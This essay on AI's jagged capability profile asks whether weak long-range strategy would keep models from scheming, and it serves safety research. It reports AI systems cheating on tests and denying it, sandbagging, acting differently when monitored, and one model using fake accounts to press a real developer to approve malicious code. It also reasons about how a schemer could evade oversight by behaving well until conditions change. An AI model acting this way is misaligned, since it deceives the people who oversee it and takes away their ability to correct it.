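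Knowing when to stop may be another gap. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 works and found no reinforcement learning method aimed explicitly at that decision. Such training might have helped the agent that spent most of a day looking for ways to promote an iPhone app. Zhang also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their coding agents to coordinate, so they may be ahead of published research.

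Small-scale training of this kind is already cheap. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, published on the AI platform Hugging Face, kashif, mhassanch and colleagues (2026) give an example that takes about five hours on two processors and costs roughly $50. They warn that multi-agent systems are hard to get working because every added agent changes the budget and the information available to the others.

### Simulated businesses as practice

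*AutoVend* (2026) lists five business simulations from 2026, covering online shops and a supermarket, and adds one of its own. Researchers built these simulations to test models, but developers could use similar ones for training.

A simulation has to sacrifice either realism or ease of scoring. *Business Arena* (2026) points out that real markets have hidden information, changing conditions and decisions that affect one another. Simplified markets leave out much of what makes business hard. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) makes its market predictable by using a fixed formula to determine what customers buy and fixed rules to determine which offers a supplier accepts. A language model only puts the supplier's decisions into words.

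Simulated businesses follow predictable rules, which makes it easy to replay a situation with a different decision, but a model trained on them may learn those rules instead of how people behave. This training will probably improve routine pricing and stock control sooner than strategy against rivals.

### AI that repairs its own weaknesses

The profile would even out faster if AI could find its own weaknesses and train them away. AI has done something like this on a small scale. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and Thomas, August 2026) introduced software that improves itself as the agent works, instead of keeping the prompts, skills and memory that a person set up in advance. With this software, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which leading systems had scored below 1% in March. The agent can see from the games whether it is making progress, so it can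 learn which changes help.

Strategy is a harder case because an AI would need good judgment to fix flaws in its own judgment. It could simulate a thousand companies, but if it misunderstood how rivals behave, every simulation would probably contain the same mistake. It would need real-world results to discover the mistake, and those arrive slowly.

Early evidence suggests that AI also can't yet do AI research by itself. Owen (2026) tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with a new evaluation called InnovationEval. People can still direct AI to build better training environments, which seems a more likely way for AI to narrow the gap in the near future.

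### Larger models and fewer examples

Learning from fewer examples would help most with skills where examples are scarce, including strategy. At the rate in the earlier example, collecting as many scored attempts as DeepSeek used would take about 44 years if each attempt lasted thirty days. Collecting a hundredth as many would take a little over five months, but no developer has shown that a model can learn strategic tasks from so much less data. Luck would also limit even a model that learned quickly.

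Training in one area could also improve other skills more in larger models. The transfer experiments in the previous section used models with at most 32 billion parameters, but Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. When Moonshot trained it on images, its scores on three text-only tests rose by about two points each. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, its score rose from 84.3% to 86.4%. This shows that training in one area can improve performance in another in a very large model, but a two-point gain on written questions doesn't show that the model would gain strategic skill.

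*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a way to think about what greater scale does. It treats tasks as points on a line, and the tasks that an AI can answer correctly as points scattered along it at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. For the tasks in between, the AI has to guess from the nearest answers it knows. The correct answers vary along the line like a random walk, so the AI's uncertainty (its expected squared error) at distance s into a gap of length L is

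σ² × s × (L − s) / L

where σ² measures how quickly the correct answers vary. The uncertainty is zero at either end of the gap and greatest in the middle, where it is σ² × L / 4. A gap four times as long therefore has four times the uncertainty in the middle.

If a larger AI has twice as many known points, the average gap and the average uncertainty both halve, but the gaps remain just as unequal in relative terms. If coding has ten times as many known points per unit of length as strategy, doubling the number in each halves the errors in both but leaves strategic errors ten times as large as coding errors. On this simple picture, a larger model can become good enough at strategy while remaining much better at code.

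Advances in training methods may help some subjects more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best performance models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. This limit stayed stable over time for most tasks but kept rising in mathematics, which suggests that new methods have improved mathematics in particular, while other abilities have depended more on scale.

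### Reasons to expect lasting unevenness

Research spending tends to go where progress is easy to measure. Paper Instruments finds that published work on training agents has mostly used checkable tasks, with coding taking the largest share. A manager can much more easily justify a method that raises a coding score by six points in three days than one that might produce better five-year plans.

In October 2025, Toner gave several reasons for expecting AI to stay uneven, including slow results, missing context and opponents who adapt. Developers are now tackling slow results by giving models partial credit, and missing context by training them on real companies' workflows. Context may remain a problem, though, because what a model learns about one university's grant system may not apply to the next. There is less sign of progress on opponents who adapt. A developer can train a model against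 today's rivals, but they will change their behaviour once they know what the model does.

Toner also expects physical work to hold AI back. Her husband is a chemist who builds and adjusts his own equipment, and she doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on experience could advise him as well as an older colleague could by video call. This limit would keep AI uneven, but it wouldn't support the ordering claim because it would delay laboratory research more than strategy. Her point about relationships supports the claim better. An AI can already build a relationship with one person by text, but it may be much longer before one can keep the trust of a group of people with different interests, over years and in live meetings.

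Toner mainly objects to people who extend a trend to its end point and ignore the order in which abilities arrive. Her example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, then continues the line to an automated AI researcher. A single line can't show one skill arriving years before another.

Morris and colleagues also expect the frontier to stay jagged, though they say this may be temporary. They suggest that more or different pretraining data might even out a model's profile, while training with verifiable rewards might make it more jagged. They argue for this expectation without measuring a trend, and their only measurements are from the two-task Gemini example.

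### What happened to earlier weaknesses

In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026), Michael Dickens argues that the simplest extrapolation from AI's history is that it will learn to do things it is now bad at. Most of its impressive abilities are in areas where it was almost useless five years earlier. He therefore criticises the common assumption that AI will improve at code and research but won't learn good strategic planning.

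Some weaknesses disappear quickly. The physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to carry out an enormous calculation in particle theory, which he chose because it seemed out of reach for lack of computing power rather than ideas. Claude completed it a month later (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*).

| Weakness | Last clear evidence of it | When AI overcame it |
|---|---|---|
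| Simple arithmetic | July 2024 (whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger) | By August 2025 |
| Writing code without constant human checking | Before 2025 | 2025 |
| Original mathematics | August 2025 | By August 2026 |
| Matching professional forecasters | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
| Running a simulated shop for a year | 2025 | By September 2026 |
| Working out unfamiliar games | Spring 2026 | By August 2026 |
| The nine-loop physics calculation | August 2026 | September 2026 |
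| Counting fingers in a picture | 2026 | Not yet, on the latest evidence |
| Working with other agents as equals | August 2026 | Not yet |
| Noticing faults of taste and judgment | November 2026 | Not yet |
| Making a profit from a real business | December 2026 | Not yet |

The table supports Dickens's view that lists of weaknesses go out of date quickly. But it is less reassuring about strategy, because nearly all the solved problems have answers or scores a computer can check, while most of the unsolved ones have slow or disputed results. Forecasting is partly an exception, since developers have to wait for events to happen but can also practise on thousands of past questions.

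The finger-counting failure is a different kind of exception. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* reports that Anthropic's Fable still failed at finger counting, although anyone can check the answer. Perhaps developers have little reason to train the skill. A newer version may have learned it.

Mollick's changing descriptions fit the same pattern. In April 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to know where they worked. By June 2026 he had given Fable a research project that it worked on for nine and a half hours. One Useful Thing's *what it feels like to work with mythos* describes the result as extremely sophisticated, with some errors and omissions an expert could spot. In November he wrote that the remaining gaps were in taste and judgment, and no longer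 in simple errors. The fingers suggest he was slightly too generous, but the overall change is clear.

Memory has improved less evenly. In *The Shape of AI*, Velikov summarises an earlier essay in which Mollick named memory and learning during use as key weaknesses that had improved little. Better software has since solved much of the memory problem in ARC-AGI-3, but agents that work without a reset still become less reliable. Mollick also described sudden improvements, such as when a Google image generator let AI produce good slide presentations. If poor memory limits strategic skill, one improvement in memory could raise several strategic abilities at once.

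Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the leading 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she raised her forecast for December to more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate was about a working week, near the top of her original range but well below the new forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks. Still, the example is a reason for caution about predicting that strategic skill will catch up quickly just because earlier forecasts were too low.

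### Why the profile could stay jagged and stop mattering

Further training could close the gap between research and strategic skill, or it could improve both while strategic skill lags by a constant amount of time. Both could also pass the levels that matter for safety while the profile remains jagged, whether the gap is shrinking, steady or growing.

In the earlier time-horizon example, with the same invented figures, the research horizon starts at 20 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and the strategic horizon starts 32 times shorter. The model reaches the 160-hour threshold for transformative research after 10.8 months. The threshold for scheming is 40 hours.

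| Strategic horizon doubles every | Strategy reaches 40 hours after | Research horizon at that time | Research horizon compared with strategic horizon | Research arrives first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 10.8 months | 160 hours | 4 times as long | 0 months |
| 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 1,280 hours | 32 times as long | 10.8 months |
| 7.2 months | 43.2 months | 81,920 hours | 2,048 times as long | 32.4 months |

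In every row, strategy becomes sufficient for scheming while the model is still much better at research. Even in the top row, where the gap is closing, the two horizons don't become equal until month 18, about seven months after strategy reaches its threshold. A developer who waited for a smooth profile before worrying about scheming would be about seven months late. In the bottom row, the gap is wider than ever when strategy reaches its threshold.

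The important quantity is therefore the time between the two thresholds, not the smoothness of the profile, and a jaggedness index can't measure that time. An AI that is better than its developers at strategy doesn't become safe because it is even better at mathematics. Morris and colleagues similarly think that highly jagged systems could transform society long before AI is generally competent, although such systems would probably need some minimum of memory or planning first.

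The calculation assumes that strategic skill keeps improving. If it stopped below the threshold for scheming, research skill would keep its lead indefinitely. But models have improved at forecasting, running simulated businesses and playing unfamiliar games in the past year, and developers have strong reasons to keep improving them. Strategic skill seems more likely to pass the threshold while the profile is still jagged, because developers can make it good enough for that without making it as good as research skill.

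Dickens doubts plans in which AI does one part of a job and people do the rest, especially plans that take several years, because AI may soon learn the people's part too. The plan for people to choose safety research and AI to carry it out is one such plan, though it could still work if the important research took months rather than years. Toner advises pushing automated safety research as hard as possible now, in the hope that it becomes one of AI's strengths early. If the profile is jagged, safety research could lag behind other abilities, which is a reason not to wait for more capable AI. Waiting would make sense if every ability improved together.

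## Whether weak long-range strategy would prevent scheming

Whether research skill arrives before the ability to scheme depends partly on how much strategic skill scheming takes. The earlier time-horizon example used invented thresholds. The real threshold depends on what an AI has to do to scheme. A long campaign of deception would take a lot of strategic skill, but behaving well and waiting for a better moment might take very little.

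### What scheming requires

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether an AI might do well in training in order to gain power later. This is slightly narrower than scheming in general, since an AI could also begin hiding its goals after training. According to Carlsmith, such an AI must understand its situation, have a goal that reaches beyond its present task, and believe that doing well in training will help it pursue that goal later.

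An AI understands its situation if it knows that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly how the world works. This takes knowledge rather than planning, and current models have a lot of that knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year of running a vending machine that it was being tested, yet it finished only twelfth. A model can therefore know a lot about its situation and still be a mediocre strategist.

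For an AI to scheme, its goal has to extend past the episode, Carlsmith's term for the period over which training pushes a model to do well. If the reward depends only on the next hour, the episode is an hour, even if customers will use the model for a year. An AI can have a goal beyond the episode without planning for it, just as a gardener can want to own her plot in ten years without any idea how to get it. But the goal must stay much the same across tasks, or the AI has nothing consistent to hide.

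Carlsmith thinks training on shorter tasks may reduce the risk of scheming. This supports the claim that research skill can arrive before strategic skill, because the quick, checkable tasks that build research skill would also be less likely to give a model long-term goals. The benefit may be shrinking as developers move to tasks that take hours and to sessions that never reset.

The requirement for scheming that takes the most strategic skill is the belief that behaving well now will help the AI achieve its goals later. The AI has to consider whether its goals will survive further training, whether an escape or takeover is likely to succeed, whether the chance will come soon enough, and how much it loses by waiting. A poor strategist would judge these questions badly but could still decide to scheme, because scheming only requires the AI to hold this belief, and the belief can be false.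 Carlsmith lists models that are wrong about this as one way scheming could arise.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than people, understands its situation, pursues goals coherently, and has trained on varied, long, real-world tasks. Such a model already has much of the strategic ability that would arrive late if research skill came first. We can infer little from his estimate about a model that runs excellent experiments but plans badly, except that he expects the risk to increase as models become more powerful.

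### How poor strategy could protect

A schemer has to do extra reasoning that an honest model can skip. It must work out that behaving well now serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act. Carlsmith thinks this could noticeably hurt its performance in training, in which case training would favour models that don't scheme. A poor strategist would do this reasoning less well and gain less from it, so the pressure against scheming should be stronger.

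But scheming also has an advantage. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well in training, so training could settle on a very simple one. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs this advantage, but he allows that the disadvantage could be too small to matter.

Poor strategists also make mistakes, and a deception that lasts for months gives them many opportunities. If an AI has a chance q of giving itself away on each occasion when it must conceal something, its chance of getting through n occasions is

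(1 − q)ⁿ

if the mistakes are independent and the developers notice all of them.

| Chance of a mistake each time | 10 occasions | 100 occasions | 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a clumsy AI would struggle to sustain a long deception. An AI that gives itself away on 1% of occasions has almost no chance of lasting a thousand of them. That protection could disappear quickly, because two tenfold improvements in reliability would raise the AI's chance of success to 90%. Computer chess went through a similar change. Engines improved steadily for decades, but within about ten years grandmasters went from expecting to win 90% of their games against computers to expecting to lose 90%.

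Whether scheming succeeds depends as much on the developers' attention as on the AI's skill. If developers overlook nine out of ten mistakes, the AI is caught no more often than one that makes a tenth as many mistakes under developers who notice them all. We can't tell how common mistakes are from the known examples of deceptive behaviour in current models, because successful deceptions would be missing from them.

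Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged AI might also need human help with complex plans. They add that complex catastrophic actions rarely depend on one narrow skill, since they combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of a field. The people who helped would see more of what the AI was doing. On this view, improvement in a model's weakest abilities is more of a warning sign than further improvement in its strongest.

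METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) fits this argument. It examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developers' knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's work, the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust.

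Starting one may take only some technical work, but keeping it going while people search for it requires planning against opponents. The ordering claim predicts roughly this gap. But the agents may have lacked technical skills as well, and the leading models have improved a lot since March. METR also left out indirect ways of undermining human control, some of which may need much less planning.

### Scheming that needs little planning

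Scheming may require no more strategy than "behave well until conditions change." The farm manager who wants the farm for himself can follow this rule for years without a detailed plan, because most of his days look exactly like an honest manager's. He has to lie only when somebody asks a question whose honest answer would expose him. In the table above, he faces ten such occasions rather than a thousand, so even with a 1% chance of giving himself away on each, he has about a 90% chance of getting through them all.

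Poor strategy would still hurt a scheming AI when it came time to act. It has to recognise when conditions have changed enough, and if it judges badly, it will move too early or never. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make this harder by making real opportunities difficult to tell apart from traps. Weak strategy is therefore better protection against a successful takeover than against the hiding that comes before it. Brad Taylor warns that a failed attempt could also do damage.

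If training punishes bad behaviour only in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well in those situations without working out the rule. Developers would see the same clean test results as they would from a scheming model, even though this model isn't deliberately hiding anything. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered a related possibility, that a model might pursue bad aims "instinctually", without any reasoning for people to notice. METR judged this unlikely, partly because the models of the time had limited capabilities.

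Quiet sabotage of research also needs little long-range planning. An AI that wanted to spoil safety research could do slightly worse work than it was capable of, one short task at a time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses this separately as "diffuse sandbagging" and argues that existing measures would probably limit the harm from the forms of misalignment it considers there. Carlsmith expects active attempts to undermine safety work to hurt a model's performance more than waiting would, which should make them easier to detect.

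Targeted sabotage requires judgment about which results matter. The leading models struggle to identify the key findings in their own research, so they would probably also struggle to identify the safety experiment that most threatened them. They would have to make all their safety work somewhat worse, which a developer could notice by comparing that work with the model's work in other fields. This is real protection, but it comes more from weak research judgment than from weak long-range strategy. It would disappear if developers fixed that weak judgment, which also makes AI less useful for safety research.

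### Harm without a long-term goal

An AI can also deceive people in dangerous ways without being a schemer. Carlsmith notes that a model whose only goal is the reward for its current task may fake good behaviour, or even try to take over, if that would secure the reward. This is more likely if the task is long.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, produced a milder example. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access allowed and the model's usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according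 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Mythos 5 was apparently trying to finish its assignment, so this wasn't scheming. But its plan with the fake accounts depended on how another person would respond, and the model came up with it during a single task. An AI therefore doesn't need to be able to plan months ahead to deceive somebody outside its test.

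Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have changed the models' behaviour in general, or the models may have realised they were being tested. If they were only reacting to the test, they were already following something like the simple rule of behaving well under observation, which requires no long-range plan.

### Plans from people and from teams

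An AI that can't write a good plan might still be able to follow one. Someone who wanted to misuse the AI could give it a plan, or it could find ideas in the many published discussions of how an AI might deceive its developers.

A borrowed plan helps most at the beginning. Once people respond in a way the plan didn't predict, the AI has to revise it, and revising plans is one of the things models have been worst at. In Kapoor and colleagues' six-day research projects, agents had clear written rules and still ignored some of them. Developers can also read a published plan and prepare for it. A person who keeps updating the plan is more dangerous, because that person supplies the skill the AI lacks. In that case the main threat is a human conspirator, and the AI's poor strategy offers hardly any protection.

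Teams of agents are harder to assess than single models, because a team could include a good forecaster, a good negotiator and a good programmer even if no one model was all three. About 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes proof, and developers already train models to divide up jobs and manage other agents. Morris and colleagues point out that tools can substantially change a model's performance, so a test of one model may miss what a whole system can do.

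But some member of the team still has to choose the goal and decide when to change course. If that member is a weak strategist, adding agents lets the team do more work without improving its judgment. Agents also still work poorly with equals that have their own goals. A conspiracy would create more opportunities for mistakes, too. If a thousand copies each have to conceal something once, the chance that at least one slips up is the same as for one copy that has to do it a thousand times.

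Copies of one model, however, may not need to conspire. If they have the same goals and judge situations in the same way, each can behave well and wait without contacting the others. Of the less familiar ways Carlsmith discusses in which scheming could make sense for an AI, the two that worry him most are AIs having similar motives by default and AIs coordinating. Similar motives would also give a model less reason to protect its own goals in training, because it could expect later models to have much the same goals. That would make scheming simpler, so a weaker strategist could do it.

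### Low scores on purpose

Every argument that weak strategy would prevent scheming depends on tests that accurately measure a model's strategic skill. A model could do badly on these tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score is strong evidence of skill, but a low score may reflect weak strategy, poor software around the model, or sandbagging.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when testers told them to. It found no evidence that any model had tried to do so spontaneously. Success rates on self-replication, in which an AI copies itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no model had attempted it without instructions.

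Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. This isn't evidence of sandbagging, because cheating raises a model's score rather than lowering it, but it does mean that researchers can't rely on a model's own account of how it behaved in a test.

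AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concluded that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were monitored. The difference could have innocent causes, such as extra instructions in one version of a test. Still, it makes the 2025 finding of no spontaneous underperformance seem a less reliable guide to current models, as does the deliberate underperformance on safety research that N8 Programs reports in GPT-6 Astra.

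Sandbagging probably doesn't explain most of the measured strategic weakness. A model sandbagging to seem harmless would have good reason to hide its skill at forecasting, negotiating and running a simulated business, yet the leading models do well at all of these. Their failures with real businesses look like ordinary mistakes, such as paying too much for advertising. Models from several developers also failed in similar ways, and it would be odd if they were all sandbagging alike.

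As models improve, low scores on strategy tests become weaker evidence that they can't scheme. A poor strategist is unlikely to see why a low score would help it, or to underperform consistently across many tests, but a good strategist could do both. The tests are therefore least trustworthy for the models most capable of scheming, where accurate results matter most.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

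Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains the most explicit version of the argument that limited ability makes an AI safe. Its first claim about misalignment is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Much therefore depends on the models lacking either covert capabilities or severe misalignment.

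Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or on training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

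Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. The conclusion is about capability in general, so it doesn't establish that weak long-range strategy keeps the models safe. They might fail at covert action for narrower technical reasons.

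Two weeks later, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. Together, the two reviews describe models whose research skill may have reached a level that calls for extra caution, but whose ability to cause a catastrophe covertly had not. This is close to what the ordering claim predicts, but the evidence covers only one developer's models at one time, and the early-warning threshold comes well before transformative research.

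The protection is also temporary, so a developer that relies mainly on its models' limitations needs another reason for confidence by the time those limitations disappear. In October 2025, limited capability was already part of METR's reason for thinking the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. A year later it was the main reason, even though the leading models' time horizons on software tasks had grown roughly tenfold. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that the relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

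### Training conceptual reasoning deliberately

Some researchers want to deliberately remove one of these limitations, weak conceptual reasoning. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, considers when people could reasonably leave important decisions to AI. Their work has led to a proposal that developers should train models in conceptual reasoning while the models are still poor at concealment. There is a serious argument for this, though it sounds reckless if weak reasoning is what prevents scheming.

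A responsible company a few months ahead of a reckless rival would have to decide which safety methods to trust, how to negotiate with the rival and with governments, and how to train later models. A later post that condenses the argument into a diagram supposes that this work could require 25–125 years of intellectual progress. To finish in three months, the company would have to work 100 to 500 times faster than people normally do. AI might speed up the work only tenfold if people checked everything important. The company would therefore have to let AIs make most strategic and research decisions without waiting for approval, which would be disastrous if the AIs were schemers.

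The safest AI for this job would be the weakest one with good enough judgment. A weaker AI is worse at hiding its goals, and the company can build it sooner and test it for longer. Deliberate training in conceptual reasoning could let a smaller model reach that level of judgment, but developers have little commercial reason to provide it, because customers can't easily compare models on conceptual reasoning. If judgment improves only as models get bigger, the company will have to build an AI that is also much better at hiding its goals.

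As an invented example, suppose each new generation of models gains 10 points in both conceptual reasoning and concealment. The company needs a model that scores 60 in conceptual reasoning, and an ordinary model at that level scores 40 in concealment. Special training adds 20 points to conceptual reasoning and 5 to concealment.

| | Conceptual reasoning | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 60 | 40 |
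| Special training, and the company stops two generations earlier | 60 | 25 |
| Special training, and the company builds the same generation anyway | 80 | 45 |

If the company stops when its AI is good enough, special training leaves it with an AI that is less capable of scheming for the same quality of judgment, provided the training improves concealment less than conceptual reasoning. If the company instead builds the same generation of AI it would have built without the training, even a small gain in concealment makes the AI more dangerous. The proposal therefore depends on a company stopping early even when a rival is close behind, and there are obvious reasons to doubt that one would.

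Such a large speed-up may also be unnecessary. The range of 100 to 500 is a guess, according to the post that condensed the argument. If a tenfold speed-up were enough, people could keep checking the work and the company wouldn't need to hand over its decisions. Better conceptual reasoning would then bring less benefit, but any improvement in concealment would still add risk.

### The objection from incoherence

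A further objection is that the proposal assumes tests can rule out a model's wish to scheme before the company relies on the model. A model may have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions and with one another, without having noticed the conflicts. Such a model doesn't scheme, because it isn't coherent or far-sighted enough to see that it has anything to hide. Tests for scheming would correctly find none.

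Better conceptual reasoning could change this. The model might examine its goals, notice that its developers would disapprove of them, resolve the conflicts between them into a single aim, and realise that the aim is safer if nobody knows about it. The special training would then cause the model to scheme as well as making it more skilled at scheming. Williawa's argument against accelerating conceptual reasoning rests on this mechanism. Tests run before the training would then be a poor guide to the model afterwards.

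Reflection could also have the opposite effect. A model whose goals are mostly good might notice a few odd ones and reject them, just as people sometimes drop a prejudice after thinking about it. Nobody knows which outcome is more likely. Researchers could test this by giving small models a hidden flaw, improving their reasoning, and measuring whether they become more honest about the flaw or better at concealing it. But small models might be too incoherent to show the effect, which is also why they are a poor test of general planning.

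The objection does not defeat the proposal in every case. In the table, the ordinary model and the smaller, specially trained one both score 60 for conceptual reasoning. If reasoning turns a muddled model into a schemer, both are equally likely to become one, but the smaller model is still worse at hiding it. A company that is certain to need a model that scores 60 would therefore still gain from the special training.

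The objection is much stronger if the company could manage with a score of 40. People would then choose the safety research and judge the results, while AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. Raising the score to 60 would give up the protection that incoherence provides in exchange for judgment that people could have supplied. Models have failed to design evaluations that METR's staff could use, which shows that weak judgment already limits AI's contribution to safety research. But it doesn't show that AI should be given better judgment, particularly while people still have time to provide it.
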